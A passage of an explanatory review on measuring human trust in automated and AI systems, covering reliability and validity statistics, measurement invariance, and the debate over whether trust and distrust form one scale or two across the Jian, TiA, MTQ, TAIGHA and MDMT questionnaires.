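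Four items with an average correlation of 0.5 have an alpha of 4 × 0.5 / (1 + 3 × 0.5) = 0.80. At the same average correlation, three items have an alpha of 0.75 and two have an alpha of 0.67. Stefana and colleagues call 0.70 adequate, 0.80 good and 0.90 excellent. They advise at least three items per subscale and accept two only if these correlate above 0.70, which corresponds to an alpha above about 0.82. Three of the TiA's six subscales have only two items, so researchers who use them should report how strongly the two correlate in their own sample.

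A high alpha does not prove that a subscale measures one dimension. For example, if six items form two groups of three, with correlations of 0.7 within each group and 0.2 between them, the average correlation is 0.4 and alpha is 2.4 / 3 = 0.80. That is a good value, even though the items clearly measure two different things. A long questionnaire can reach a respectable alpha even when its items are very weakly correlated. *Feasibility of a multimodal AI-based clinical assessment platform in emergency care*, the pilot study that used the TiA, reports an alpha of 0.76 for all 19 items together. By the standardized formula, an average correlation of about 0.14 is enough to produce that value. It does not show whether the two items on the developers' intentions form a reliable subscale.

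Near-identical items can also produce a high alpha. Three versions of "The system is reliable" might correlate at 0.9, for an alpha of 0.96. Three items on accuracy, breakdowns and difficult cases might correlate at only 0.5, for an alpha of 0.75, and still measure performance better because they cover more of it. A respondent who misunderstands "reliable" also repeats the error on all three versions, and the formula counts this shared error as part of the dimension.

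Alkhadim estimated the size of this effect using 37 students' answers to three items on how much they want to do better than others. The average correlation between the items was 0.75 and alpha was 0.90. After Alkhadim removed the part of the correlations that a measure of similarity in wording could explain, the average fell to 0.56 and alpha to 0.79. The correction is crude, since items may resemble each other because they are about the same dimension, but it shows why an extremely high alpha is not always a good sign. *Making sense of Cronbach's alpha* cites a recommended maximum of 0.90. The two subscales in *The persuasive power of large language models* had alphas of 0.94 and 0.95, which may reflect some repetition among their items.

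The goals of measuring an attitude and predicting what people will do also conflict. According to *Measurement versus prediction in the construction of patient-reported outcome questionnaires*, measurement calls for items that correlate highly with each other, while prediction calls for items that correlate weakly, because each can then add new information. A researcher who wants to predict whether operators will switch off an automatic controller might therefore choose different items from one who wants a precise trust score.

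Alpha depends on the respondents as well as the items. In the emergency-care pilot, a widely used questionnaire on ease of use had an alpha of only 0.44. Nearly all the patients found the system extremely easy to use, so their answers varied too little for the items to correlate strongly.

Stefana and colleagues suggest reporting McDonald's omega alongside alpha. Omega uses the loadings from a factor analysis and does not assume they are equal. Körber reported good to excellent omega values for all six TiA subscales.

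Researchers can also retest the same people later, as Cui and colleagues did after 32 days. For products people had used, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.70 for performance, 0.81 for purpose and only 0.55 for process. Process also had the lowest alpha, 0.62, so its low correlation is more likely due to a lot of error in the score than to real changes in opinion.

### Validity

A questionnaire can give consistent scores while measuring the wrong thing, so researchers also need evidence of validity. Some comes from the reviews, in which experts and future respondents check that the items cover the dimension, and some comes from comparing the scores with something outside the questionnaire.

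Körber found that people gave lower trust ratings to an unreliable automated driving system than to a reliable one. He also found that, in a driving simulator, trust ratings predicted how much people relied on an automated driving system and how they monitored it with their eyes. Comparing ratings with behavior is better than comparing them with another questionnaire, because people who agree with everything will score high on both questionnaires but won't necessarily look away from the road. But Cui and colleagues object that Körber's tests of reliability and validity were based on only 58 people.

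Even with a larger sample, those results would be better evidence that the TiA measures trust in general than that its subscales measure different things. Someone with a vaguely good opinion of a system would probably rate everything about it highly and also rely on it more. To show that the subscales are distinct, researchers have to change one property of a system and find that the matching subscale moves more than the others. For example, a rise in errors should lower ratings of reliability and competence more than ratings of the developers' intentions. The MTQ experiment that compared human and automated support came closer to such a test, since it found an effect mainly on one subscale.

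Sun and colleagues also found that trust scores correlated at 0.44 with how often people used generative AI and at 0.38 with how addicted to it they felt. Both correlations are in the expected direction, but people reported their own use and addiction in the same survey, so their answering habits may have inflated the results. The correlation with addiction also shows why evidence that the scale is valid is not evidence that more trust is better.

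### Reading a set of subscale scores

The emergency-care pilot took place at Marburg University Hospital in Germany in April 2025. Twenty patients with non-urgent complaints, mostly injuries, each spent about ten minutes with an AI system. An avatar asked about their symptoms while sensors recorded their heart rate, breathing and other vital signs. The system then assigned an urgency category, suggested a diagnosis and wrote a report for the staff. The patients filled in the TiA immediately afterwards, answering on a scale from 1 to 5.

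| TiA subscale | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Intention of developers | 4.40 | 0.74 |
| Understandability and predictability | 4.12 | 0.81 |
| Trust in automation | 3.92 | 0.96 |
| Reliability and competence | 3.62 | 0.41 |
| Propensity to trust | 3.30 | 1.06 |
| Familiarity | 1.62 | 1.32 |

Even with only 20 people, chance is unlikely to explain the gap between the scores for the developers' intentions and those for the system's reliability and competence. The 95% confidence intervals do not overlap, running from about 4.05 to 4.75 for intentions and from about 3.43 to 3.81 for reliability and competence.

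The items themselves may explain part of it, though, because some statements are easier to agree with than others, whatever a person thinks of the system. The reliability and competence subscale includes "The system might make sporadic errors", which researchers score in reverse, so agreement lowers the result. A patient who thinks highly of a system may still agree, since any machine might make an occasional error. Patients have less reason to disagree with "The developers are trustworthy", especially if they are volunteers in a university hospital. It is quite possible that most systems score higher on intentions than on competence. Researchers would have to compare 3.62 with another system's score on the same subscale to know whether it is low. The pilot also did not assess how often the suggested diagnoses were right, so it cannot show whether the score is justified.

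Familiarity had a mean of 1.62, close to the bottom of the scale, but the largest standard deviation of any subscale. That combination is possible only if most patients had no experience with similar systems and a few had a lot, so the mean describes neither group well.

Familiarity is also a good reason not to combine all six subscales. Their average is 3.50, but without familiarity and propensity to trust it is 4.02. Combining all six would make the patients appear to trust the system about half a point less, mainly because it was new to them.

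### When averages are comparable across groups

A comparison on the same subscale has a condition of its own, which psychologists call measurement invariance: the items must work in the same way in both groups. To see why, it helps to add an intercept to the factor equation:

answer = intercept + loading × dimension + error.

An item's intercept is the expected answer from someone at the zero point of the dimension. Suppose German and British radiologists trust an AI equally, but one of the subscale's four items sounds harsher in German, so German radiologists answer it 0.8 points lower than British ones. Their average on the subscale will be 0.2 points lower. With enough participants, this difference will be statistically significant even though the two groups trust the AI equally.

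Researchers usually test for this in stages, and at each stage they check whether the model fits noticeably worse than before:

- configural invariance, where the same items belong to the same factors in each group;
- metric invariance, where the loadings are also equal;
- scalar invariance, where the intercepts are equal too.

Equal loadings are enough to compare relationships, such as whether trust goes with frequent use in both countries. Comparing averages also requires equal intercepts.

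In the survey by Sun and colleagues, the factors and loadings were the same in China and the United States, but some intercepts differed, meaning that Chinese and American respondents with the same level of trust answered certain items differently. The researchers gave those items a separate intercept in each country and relied on the others for the comparison. Simply averaging the answers leaves the bias in the scores. Between men and women, the items passed every stage of invariance testing. Stefana and colleagues note that full invariance is particularly hard to achieve across cultures, so a difference between two countries in raw trust scores deserves some suspicion until someone has tested the items for invariance.

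The same problem arises when comparing systems or points in time. Cui and colleagues found two factors for driving systems people had not used and three for navigation they used regularly, so the comparison fails even at the first stage. The separate process score for navigation has no counterpart for the driving systems. No one rated the same product before and after using it, so the surveys cannot show whether experience or the type of product caused the difference. Experience could also change how people understand an item. Before seeing any explanations, users may agree with "I was able to understand why things happened" because nothing puzzled them. Detailed explanations may make them realise how much they had missed, and their score could fall even though they now understand more.

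Tests of invariance usually need hundreds of people, so a study the size of the emergency-care pilot has to rely on others' tests, and it can do so only if it uses the same items. *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) describes its trust questionnaire as an adaptation of the TiA, but it has ten reworded items in four subscales, one of which, confidence in automation, is not among Körber's six. One item, "I am inclined to delegate decisions to this system when explanations are provided", combines trust, explanations and an intention to rely on the system. Such items may suit a study of explanations, but Körber's evidence does not apply to them, and their averages cannot be compared with the TiA scores of the patients in Marburg.

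## Whether different trust questionnaires measure the same thing

Researchers use many different questionnaires and call the result of each one trust. *Converging Measures and an Emergent Model* (Razin and Feigh, 2023) reviewed 173 experiments on trust in machines and identified 62 separate instruments. About a third of the experiments used a measure the researchers had developed themselves, and about one in eight relied on a single question. Another review, *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, found that self-made measures were the most common kind, usually a single item on how much the person trusted the system.

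Razin and Feigh found no analysis of reliability or validity for 24% of the 62 instruments, and only Cronbach's alpha for another 24%.

Scores from two trust questionnaires can be converted into each other only if both questionnaires measure the same attitude. Celsius and Fahrenheit readings can be converted because both measure temperature. To find out whether two questionnaires measure the same attitude, researchers can compare what the items cover, or give both to the same people and check whether those who score high on one also score high on the other.

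### The Jian scale

More than a fifth of the experiments in Razin and Feigh's sample used a scale that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. The next most popular instrument appeared in 8%. The Jian scale has 12 statements, which people rate from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely").

| Distrust items | Trust items |
|---|---|
| The system is deceptive | I am confident in the system |
| The system behaves in an underhanded manner | The system provides security |
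| I am suspicious of the system's intent, action, or output | The system has integrity |
| I am wary of the system | The system is dependable |
| The system's action will have a harmful or injurious outcome | The system is reliable |
| | I am familiar with the system |
| | I can trust the system |

Jian and colleagues built their questionnaire from words that people associate with trust rather than from a theory of trust. *Measuring trust* (2023) describes how they collected the words, studied them with a questionnaire, and then had people judge how similar they were, two at a time. They grouped similar words into clusters and based the 12 statements on these. Because ratings of trust and distrust correlated at −0.95 to −0.96 (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024, *To Trust or Distrust AI*), Jian and colleagues treated the two as opposite ends of a single dimension.

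However, the people in that study rated words, not a machine. They may agree that "deceptive" is a word for distrust and a poor word for trust, but that does not show how they would answer trust and distrust items about a system they had used. The HRI Scale Database notes that Jian and colleagues tested words, while the final scale consists of statements, and that they did not report how they turned the words into statements. They also gave no definition of trust and no test of reliability or validity. The scale meets 6 of the database's 13 criteria, compared with 8 for Körber's TiA.

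In *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?*, Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues examined whether the scale biases responses. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* cites their work as evidence that the scale overstates trust, and also mentions a finding that it is less sensitive than other measures.

To get a single total, researchers reverse the distrust items, so that 1 becomes 7 and 7 becomes 1, and average all 12. If *T* is a person's average on the seven trust items and *D* is their average on the five distrust items, the total is

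(7*T* + 5(8 − *D*)) / 12.

Suppose one person has never used a chatbot and gives low answers to everything, with *T* = 2 and *D* = 2. Another has used it a lot, admires some of its work and has caught it inventing facts, with *T* = 5 and *D* = 6.2. Both have a total of 3.67. If trust and distrust are opposite ends of a single dimension, answers like these should be rare and mostly due to error. If they are two separate attitudes, the total doesn't show the large difference between these people.

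### One total or two scores

Scharowski and colleagues tested 1,485 people in the United States to see whether trust and distrust are opposite ends of a single dimension. Each person watched a video of a chatbot and a video of an automated car, one working well and the other badly, and rated the AI on the Jian scale after each. The chatbot either answered simple questions correctly or claimed that 50 is bigger than 5,000. The car either drove safely through a city or approached a crosswalk without seeming to slow down for a pedestrian.

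A one-factor model fitted the answers poorly (CFI = 0.887, RMSEA = 0.157). Using separate factors for trust and distrust clearly improved the fit (CFI = 0.952, RMSEA = 0.103), but the RMSEA was still well above the usual limit of 0.06, so two factors do not fully describe the answers either.

The trust and distrust scores correlated at −0.70, much weaker than the −0.95 in the original word study. Even −0.70 overstates how closely the two are related, because it combines ratings of good and bad systems. Nearly everyone trusted the good systems more and distrusted them less, which produces a strong negative correlation by itself. Removing this effect using the published averages and standard deviations leaves a correlation of about −0.46 among people who had watched the same video, or about −0.55 after a correction for random error.

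Scharowski and colleagues recommend averaging the trust items and the distrust items separately, without reversing any, and reporting both scores instead of a single total.

McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, found much the same pattern but drew a different conclusion. In their first study, 270 people read a short story about a self-driving car, a phone-plan assistant or a medical diagnosis app that had performed well or badly. In the second, another 270 read stories in which an AI had treated the user fairly or unfairly. The unfair phone-plan assistant, for example, put sponsored plans at the top of its list without saying so. Exploratory factor analysis of the first study's data gave two factors, though "I am wary of the system" loaded on both. A two-factor model fitted the second study's data fairly well (CFI = 0.96, RMSEA = 0.09).

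McGrath and colleagues nevertheless averaged all 12 items, mainly because the scale's alpha of 0.94 suggested to them that the items measure a similar construct. They also thought that reversed items might have created the second factor, or that both factors might belong to a broader trust factor.

An alpha of 0.94 is weak evidence that trust and distrust are a single factor, because one would expect that value whether or not distrust is separate. The figures that Scharowski and colleagues report for their two subscales also imply an alpha of about 0.94 for all 12 items, yet a single factor clearly failed in their data.

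In every story, the total was still at least 1.5 standard deviations higher for the better AI, and it predicted how willing people were to use the system. So the total is adequate for finding out which of two very different systems people prefer, but less suitable for explaining why, or for deciding whether a low score comes from suspicion or from a lack of confidence. Reporting the two scores separately keeps the information that the total loses, and readers can still calculate the total from them.

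### The three-item short form

Twelve items take too long for a study that measures trust every few minutes, so McGrath and colleagues also made a short form. They looked for items that correlated strongly with the rest of the scale and with people's intention to use the AI. "I am familiar with the system" did worst, with correlations of only 0.33 to 0.39 with the other items, which is not surprising, because people can be very familiar with a system they distrust. The short form consists of three trust items:

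- I am confident in the AI assistant.
- The AI assistant is reliable.
- I can trust the AI assistant.

In two further studies, with 182 and 180 people, half the participants filled in the full scale and half the short form. The short form separated good from bad performance by 2.1 standard deviations, compared with 1.6 for the full scale. It separated fair from unfair treatment by 1.9, compared with 1.8.

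The second result is surprising, since none of the three items is about honesty or integrity. People who learn that an assistant has favoured its sponsors may lose confidence in it generally. But the user in the unfair story also ended up with a plan that cost more than necessary, so the assistant had also performed badly. A better test would use an assistant that hid its sponsorship but still happened to recommend the best plan.

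The alpha of 0.97 implies that the three items correlate at about 0.92 on average, so they nearly repeat the same question. The short form is better tested than most self-made questions as a quick measure of general confidence. It does not measure distrust, and its scores are not interchangeable with totals from the full scale. In the study of performance, people who read about the bad assistant averaged 2.66 on the short form and 3.45 on the full scale.

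### Two scales and the same people

The Jian scale was developed from words related to trust, whereas Chancey and colleagues designed theirs to fit Lee and See's theory. They took items from an older questionnaire by Madsen and Gregor, using those on perceived reliability for the performance subscale, those on understandability for process, and those on faith for purpose.

*Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs*, published in *Human Factors* in 2024, compares the two scales using data from four experiments with a total of 129 students. The students steered a simple flight simulator with a joystick while an imperfect alarm system helped them monitor the instruments, and they rated their trust in the alarm system on both scales. Because they gave ratings more than once, the analysis had to be multilevel, meaning that it separated differences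 between people from changes in one person's answers.

The subscales of each questionnaire formed the expected factors, but overall trust on the Jian scale was only weakly related to overall trust on the Chancey scale. This was mostly because the Jian distrust items did not predict any of the Chancey subscales. The Jian trust items predicted all three, but only with small to medium effects.

The choice of scale could change the conclusion of an experiment, so two competent teams could study the same alarm and publish conflicting findings about trust. In one of the four experiments, students with three tasks reported more trust on the Jian scale than students with two, while their scores on the Chancey scale were about the same. In another, a harder steering task affected trust on the Chancey scale but not on the Jian scale. An effect can be significant on one scale but not the other by chance,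 so these cases are weaker evidence than the factor analysis.

Some pairs of questionnaires agree much better. Scharowski and colleagues also used a short questionnaire on trust in the particular situation, and its scores correlated at 0.85 with the Jian trust items. By the same calculation as before, the correlation among viewers of the same video was still about 0.73. The setting may therefore partly explain the weak result in the flight simulator. The students all rated one simple alarm, and the failures came at random, so items about deception and harm may have meant little to them. Someone who does not think an alarm can be underhanded may still rate its reliability high or low.

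The result means that researchers who base a hypothesis on performance, process and purpose should not test it with a Jian total. It does not show that only one of the two scales measures trust. The MTQ builds on the same theory as the Chancey scale, but subscales with the same name differ. The MTQ's purpose items concern the intentions behind a system, whereas faith in the Chancey scale is closer to a belief that the system will cope with situations the person has not seen.

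### Comparing the items

Comparing the wording of questionnaires requires only their items, so it can include far more questionnaires than comparing answers, which requires people who have filled in both. *Measuring trust* compares 46 questionnaires containing 626 items in total. Of these, 27 are about automation and the rest are about people or online shops. The MTQ is not among the 46.

The method represents each word as a list of 100 numbers, which a program calculated from a large collection of text. Words that occur in similar contexts get similar numbers. The method then averages the numbers for the words in each item, giving more weight to words that are distinctive of that item. A second program places the items on a flat map, keeping similar ones close together as far as possible.

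Questionnaires about automation were mostly in one region of the map, and those about people were mostly in another. Words such as "reliable" and "perform" were typical of the automation questionnaires, and words such as "honest" and "cheat" were typical of those about people. The Jian scale uses both kinds of words, and some of its items were close to items from a well-known questionnaire on trust between people.

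The map also shows how broad each questionnaire is, measured as the average distance of its items from their centre. This distance was 3.3 for the Chancey scale, 53.0 for the Jian scale and 72.2 for Körber's TiA. *Measuring trust* suggests using a narrow questionnaire to study one quality, such as reliability, and a broad one to study several.

That advice needs some caution. The Chancey scale's items are very close together on the map, but people's answers to them formed three separate factors. Items that share most of their words can still be about different things, and people can answer differently worded items in the same way. The map is useful for finding candidates, but researchers still have to read the items and test how people answer them.

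Razin and Feigh compared the factors that researchers had found in people's answers to trust questionnaires, and they argue that the field is converging despite its confusing vocabulary. They grouped the factors from 25 questionnaires with adequate evidence into ten kinds. Trust in a system's capability appeared in 76% of the questionnaires. Affective trust, which they define as trusting a system to support one's goals, appeared in 60%, and a shared mental model, which includes understanding how the system works, appeared in 48%. These three kinds are close to the MTQ's performance, purpose and transparency subscales. But Razin and Feigh count usefulness as part of capability, while the MTQ separates utility from performance.

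This convergence depends a good deal on how one sorts the factors. Razin and Feigh list Körber's subscale on the developers' intentions under both affective trust, where one would expect it, and the shared mental model. Two questionnaires can also both have a capability factor and still produce capability scores that disagree. The Jian and Chancey scales both cover reliability, but their scores were only modestly related. The lists of factors are better evidence that researchers consider similar topics important than that their questionnaires are interchangeable.

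### The case for a separate distrust score

Some researchers now design questionnaires with separate trust and distrust scores from the start. Kopka, Majeed and colleagues (2025), in *The Trust in AI-Generated Health Advice (TAIGHA) Scale and Short Version (TAIGHA-S)*, did so for people who ask an AI about their symptoms. They define distrust as a protective stance in which a person avoids the advice because they expect it to do harm, so merely doubting that the advice will help does not count as distrust.

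GPT-4.1, a language model, wrote 60 candidate items. Software removed items that were too similar or did not fit consistently into one group, and ten experts then judged whether the remaining 28 were relevant. The final version has ten items, five for trust and five for distrust. Both sets include items about beliefs, such as whether following the advice could pose health risks, and about feelings, such as comfort or unease.

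To test TAIGHA, Kopka and colleagues gave each of 385 UK adults a description of a real patient's case. They decided whether they would seek emergency care, see a doctor within days, or wait for the problem to improve. The participants then read an AI's advice, decided again and filled in the questionnaires. A two-factor model fitted well, with a CFI of 0.98 and an RMSEA of 0.07. TAIGHA's trust score correlated with the Jian scale at 0.67 and its distrust score at −0.66, so the two questionnaires overlap considerably but are not equivalent.

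The practical argument for two scores is that they might need different interventions to change them. Kopka and colleagues suggest that citing sources could make people less suspicious of health advice without making them more confident in it. A developer who saw only a total score might conclude that the sources had hardly helped. Two scores could also show whether people reject good advice because they expect harm from it or because they see no benefit in it.

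Scharowski and colleagues add a theoretical argument from research on trust between people. On this view, trust and distrust are two ways of dealing with uncertainty. Trust lets a person set bad outcomes aside and go ahead, whereas distrust makes them concentrate on them and protect themselves. A person could then be low on both or high on both. In their example, someone who uses a chatbot for the first time is low on both because they have no grounds for either attitude. Someone high on both might trust the chatbot to write poems but check every scientific reference it gives.

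The newcomer is the better example because a total score cannot distinguish ignorance from a mixed opinion, although a "don't know" option would record ignorance more directly. The person who likes the poems and checks the references trusts the chatbot with one task and distrusts it with another. A single scale from distrust to trust would describe them well if the questionnaire covered each task separately.

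The TAIGHA results also give only limited support to the idea that trust and distrust are separate attitudes. Kopka and colleagues call the two orthogonal, which normally means uncorrelated, but their factors correlated at −0.84. The trust score did predict behaviour more strongly than the distrust score. Among people whose first decision differed from the AI's advice, the correlation with switching to that advice was 0.37 for trust and −0.19 for distrust, compared with 0.26 for the Jian scale.

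If distrust is a protective stance separate from low trust, people with high distrust should reject advice more often than others with the same level of trust. The published correlations allow a rough check. Trust and distrust scores correlated at −0.78 in the whole sample. If the correlation was the same among people whose first decision differed from the advice, those with more distrust were slightly more likely to follow the advice than others with the same level of trust. This is the opposite of the prediction, but the effect is small and could easily be chance.

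### Negative wording as a rival explanation

Every trust item on the Jian scale and TAIGHA is favourable to the AI, and every distrust item is unfavourable. The two factors could therefore reflect how people respond to favourable and unfavourable statements. Some people tend to agree with whatever they read, and others answer quickly and miss that the direction has changed. Both make answers to items in the same direction more alike and weaken the negative correlation between trust and distrust items. For this reason, Razin and Feigh warn against factors made up of only positive or only negative items.

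A simple calculation shows how large the effect could be. Suppose that trust and distrust are exact opposites, and that a share *c* of people misread the negative items and answer them as if they were positive. If the average answer is in the middle of the scale, the correlation between the two scores is

−(1 − 2*c*).

With *c* = 0.15, it is −0.70, as Scharowski and colleagues found for all videos together. But producing the −0.55 among people who watched the same video takes more than a fifth of the participants. That seems too many for misreading alone, because the researchers included two items to catch inattentive participants. A habit of agreeing could account for some of the rest.

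Two results favour the wording explanation. In the analyses by Scharowski and colleagues and by McGrath and colleagues, "The system has integrity" grouped with reliability and confidence, not with deceptiveness, although integrity is much closer to being the opposite of deceptiveness. TAIGHA has one item on feeling comfortable following the AI's advice and another on feeling uncomfortable following it. The first averaged 3.78 out of 5 and the second 2.32, close to the 2.22 expected if the two were exact opposites.

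The videos also changed trust and distrust by almost the same amount, as these averages show.

| System | Trust, good version | Trust, bad version | Distrust, good version | Distrust, bad version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 4.57 | 2.00 | 2.31 | 4.81 |
| Automated car | 4.10 | 2.06 | 2.90 | 4.95 |

The chatbot's errors lowered trust by 2.57 points and raised distrust by 2.50. For the car, trust fell by 2.04 points and distrust rose by 2.05. We would expect such similar changes if trust and distrust were opposite ends of a single dimension, but two separate attitudes could also respond equally to failures this obvious.

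Scharowski and colleagues cite people's feelings as evidence that trust and distrust are separate attitudes. Positive feelings correlated at 0.41 with trust but only −0.17 with distrust, while negative feelings correlated at −0.32 with trust and 0.46 with distrust. If distrust were simply the reverse of trust, the figures in each pair should be equal apart from the sign. But a habit of choosing high numbers raises all four correlations and could explain the differences, so they don't establish whether the attitudes are separate. For example, adding 0.12 to true values of 0.29 and −0.29 gives the first pair, and an addition of 0.07 would be enough for the second.

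Scharowski and colleagues accept that wording could explain their two factors, and they mention questionnaires on usability and website design in which negative wording has distorted the factors. They still prefer two scores because theories of trust give a reason to expect two attitudes, trust and distrust, while there is no similar reason in the case of a website's appearance. That is a fair reason to keep looking for a separate attitude of distrust, but it cannot show that these particular items measure one.

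Better items could help to settle the question. Researchers would need favourable and unfavourable versions for both supposed attitudes, for example:

| | Favourable to the AI | Unfavourable to the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | I am confident in the AI | I lack confidence in the AI |
| Wariness | I see no need to be wary of the AI | I am wary of the AI |

Answers should group by row if confidence and wariness are separate attitudes, and by column if wording creates the factors. The Jian scale and TAIGHA have items only in the top left and bottom right cells, so both explanations predict the same grouping of answers on these two questionnaires.

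Researchers could also check whether the gap between the two scores comes from how a person habitually answers questionnaires. They could ask the same people to rate favourable and unfavourable statements about something unrelated, such as their satisfaction with a kettle. People who agree with both kinds of statement about both the kettle and the AI probably tend to agree with statements in general, rather than having a complicated attitude to AI.

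An experiment that changed one score without changing the other would be stronger evidence for two attitudes. Researchers might tell one group that a health AI's owner earns money from referrals, and show another group that the AI makes more mistakes. If the first group became more wary but no less confident, and the second less confident but no more wary, the results would be hard to explain by a single attitude or by a habit of answering questions in a certain way. The experiment should also record whether people check the advice, because if wariness is protective, it should lead to more checking even among people who are equally confident in the AI.

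## Adapting the questionnaire when people cannot judge a dimension

Factor analysis and reliability tests show how people's answers relate to each other, but not whether people had any basis for them. Someone who has never found out whether a system was right can still rate its reliability, and that rating counts as much as anyone else's. This problem arises most often with performance, because people need some knowledge of the system's results to judge it.

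### Why people may be unable to judge

People often get no feedback on whether an automated system was right. A radiologist who accepts an AI's "benign" label may never learn whether the nodule was malignant. A driver who works the hours that a scheduling tool recommends learns how much they earned, but not how much they would have earned by working other hours.

Some tasks have no agreed right answer. *Cooperative Design Optimization through Natural Language Interaction* compared two AI design tools by having participants adjust five settings of a simulated app. One app had settings such as advertising density and notification frequency, and the aim was to get both high daily revenue and good user ratings. A design that earns more but pleases users less is neither better nor worse than one that does the opposite. Participants had to find three designs that could not be improved on one measure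 without doing worse on the other, and they could not easily tell whether they had succeeded. The researchers could compare everyone's designs afterwards, and found no significant difference in quality between the two tools.

Participants may also have too little experience of the system to judge a dimension. In *Humans vs. Robots*, Merwin, Hammack and colleagues (2026) showed 106 people videos of a human hand or one of two robotic hands pointing at a toy box. They left out a subscale on how safe the hand seemed because participants never interacted with the hand.

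Finally, a question may make no sense for the system. Malle and Ullman (2023), in *Measuring Human-Robot Trust with the MDMT (Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust)*, give the example of a question about the ethical integrity of a convolutional net, a type of neural network often used to recognise images.

Instead of changing the questionnaire, researchers can sometimes help people judge the dimension by letting them use the system for longer or telling them which of its outputs were right. But if the system's real users never learn which outputs were right, an experiment that gives this feedback measures the trust of people who know more than those users. More experience also won't help if the dimension doesn't apply to the system, as when people are asked to rate the integrity of a smoke alarm.

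### What people answer instead

In *Can You Trust Your Trust Measure?*, Chita-Tegmark, Law and colleagues (2021) tested whether people think the items in trust questionnaires apply to robots. Participants could mark an item as not applicable to robots in general or not applicable to the particular robot. In one study, a robot with no human features helped people escape a fire, and in another, a humanoid robot played a game. Many participants marked items such as "This robot is principled" as not applicable. How often they did so differed between the two studies, even for "robots in general", which should not depend on the particular robot. Researchers therefore can't make one permanent list of the items that make sense for robots.

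Most questionnaires do not have these options. Without them, people who cannot judge a dimension may reinterpret the item, guess, answer from a general impression of the system, choose the midpoint or, on a percentage scale, answer 0%. These responses affect the scores in different ways.

When people who cannot judge a dimension choose the midpoint, the average scores of different systems move closer together. Suppose people who can judge two systems rate them 6 and 3 on a scale from 1 to 7, and the 40% of the sample who cannot judge choose 4. The averages are then 5.2 and 3.4, so the difference shrinks from 3 points to 1.8. In general, if a share *q* of the sample chooses the midpoint for both systems, the difference is multiplied by 1 − *q*.

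If 30% of people give a robot 0 out of 7 for being principled because they find the question absurd, and the rest give it 5 on average, the overall average falls to 3.5. That looks like mild doubt about the robot's principles, though none of the respondents may hold that opinion.

Guesses add random error. On the MTQ's four-point scale, they also pull the average towards 2.5 if people guess in both directions equally often.

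Answers based on a general impression are harder to detect. People who like a system's interface may agree with every performance item for that reason. Their answers will be consistent, so Cronbach's alpha will be high, and performance will correlate strongly with the other subscales. The data will look just like those from people who checked the system carefully and found it good at everything.

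The labels on the answer scale can add to the confusion. In *Missing Pieces*, Chen, Sadeh and colleagues (2024) studied 51 gig drivers for companies such as Uber and DoorDash. The drivers used a tool that recommended working hours and estimated their earnings, then rated statements about it from "strongly disagree" (1) to "strongly agree" (5). The middle answer, "not sure", counted as 3. A driver who could not judge the tool therefore got the same score as one who had used it for a week and found it average.

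### Leaving the subscale out

The simplest remedy is to drop the subscale. *Cooperative Design Optimization through Natural Language Interaction* did this with the MTQ in its study of design tools. It used the purpose, transparency and utility subscales, with three items each, and omitted the performance subscale because participants could hardly judge whether they had achieved their goals.

That reason is sensible, but it doesn't quite match the performance items, which cover how well the system does its task. Participants could judge some of that, such as whether the tool's suggestions followed their requests, and a few doubted that they did. The reason also raises a question about the utility subscale, which the researchers kept, because people who can't tell whether their designs are good can judge how much effort a tool saves them but not whether it leads to better designs. The utility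 item "The system makes my work more difficult" avoids this problem because it is about effort, but an item on whether the tool improved the results would not.

The researchers expected people to place more trust in the tool that gave explanations, but concluded that the results did not support this, since none of the three subscales differed significantly between the tools (p = 0.090 for purpose, 0.627 for transparency and 0.347 for utility). But only 12 people took part. Even if everyone used both tools, a study of that size would have at least an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it were about 0.9 standard deviations or larger. Participants may also have thought one tool more competent than the other, which the remaining subscales would not show.

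Losing the performance subscale is especially harmful because, in the study by Roesler and colleagues, performance and utility were the two subscales that correlated most strongly with a single question about trust.

Leaving it out can also change who appears to trust a system more. Suppose two people have these scores on the MTQ:

| | Performance | Utility | Purpose | Transparency | Average of all four | Average without performance |
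|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | 2.0 | 3.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.88 | 3.17 |
| Person B | 3.8 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 3.08 | 2.83 |

B seems to trust the system more than A does when all four subscales are counted, but less when performance is left out, even though neither has changed their mind. B thinks the system works very well but finds it less useful and harder to understand than A does.

The order reverses because performance makes up a quarter of the full composite and the average of the other subscales makes up three quarters. B ranks ahead on the full composite if its lead in performance is more than three times A's lead on the average of the other subscales. Here B leads by 1.8 points in performance and A leads by 0.33 on the others, so B's lead is more than five times A's. The same reversal can happen with two systems if one is accurate but hard to understand and the other is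 easy to understand but only moderately accurate.

Researchers can avoid the reversal by reporting each subscale separately, as the study of design tools did. If they want a composite, they should not compare it with composites from the full MTQ.

Leaving out a subscale works better when its questions make no sense for any of the systems researchers are comparing. Malle and Ullman designed their questionnaire with this in mind. They suggest that research on self-driving cars may need only the performance subscales, while research on social robots that talk may also need the morality subscales.

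### The MDMT and its "Does Not Fit" option

The Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT) measures trust in people, robots and other machines, so some of its items are bound to suit some of them badly. Its first version has four subscales of four items each. People rate each item, a single word or short phrase, from 0 ("not at all") to 7 ("very").

| Broad factor | Subscale | Items | Cronbach's alpha |
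|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity trust | Reliable | reliable, predictable, someone you can count on, consistent | 0.92 |
| Capacity trust | Capable | capable, skilled, competent, meticulous | 0.92 |
| Moral trust | Ethical | ethical, respectable, principled, has integrity | 0.81 |
| Moral trust | Sincere | sincere, genuine, candid, authentic | 0.79 |

Malle and Ullman started with 62 words and phrases connected with trustworthiness. They asked people whether each one was closer to trusting an agent to complete a task or to trusting it not to put them at risk. They expected two groups of words but found four. In a further study, people sorted 32 words into bins for these four types and a fifth bin for everything else. Between 51% and 88% of people agreed on where the best words in each bin belonged.

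For the second version, 92 people sorted 41 terms into as many groups as they liked, from two to six. About three quarters made at least four groups, although making fewer would have been less work. The results suggested a fifth dimension, benevolence, so the second version has five subscales and 20 items.

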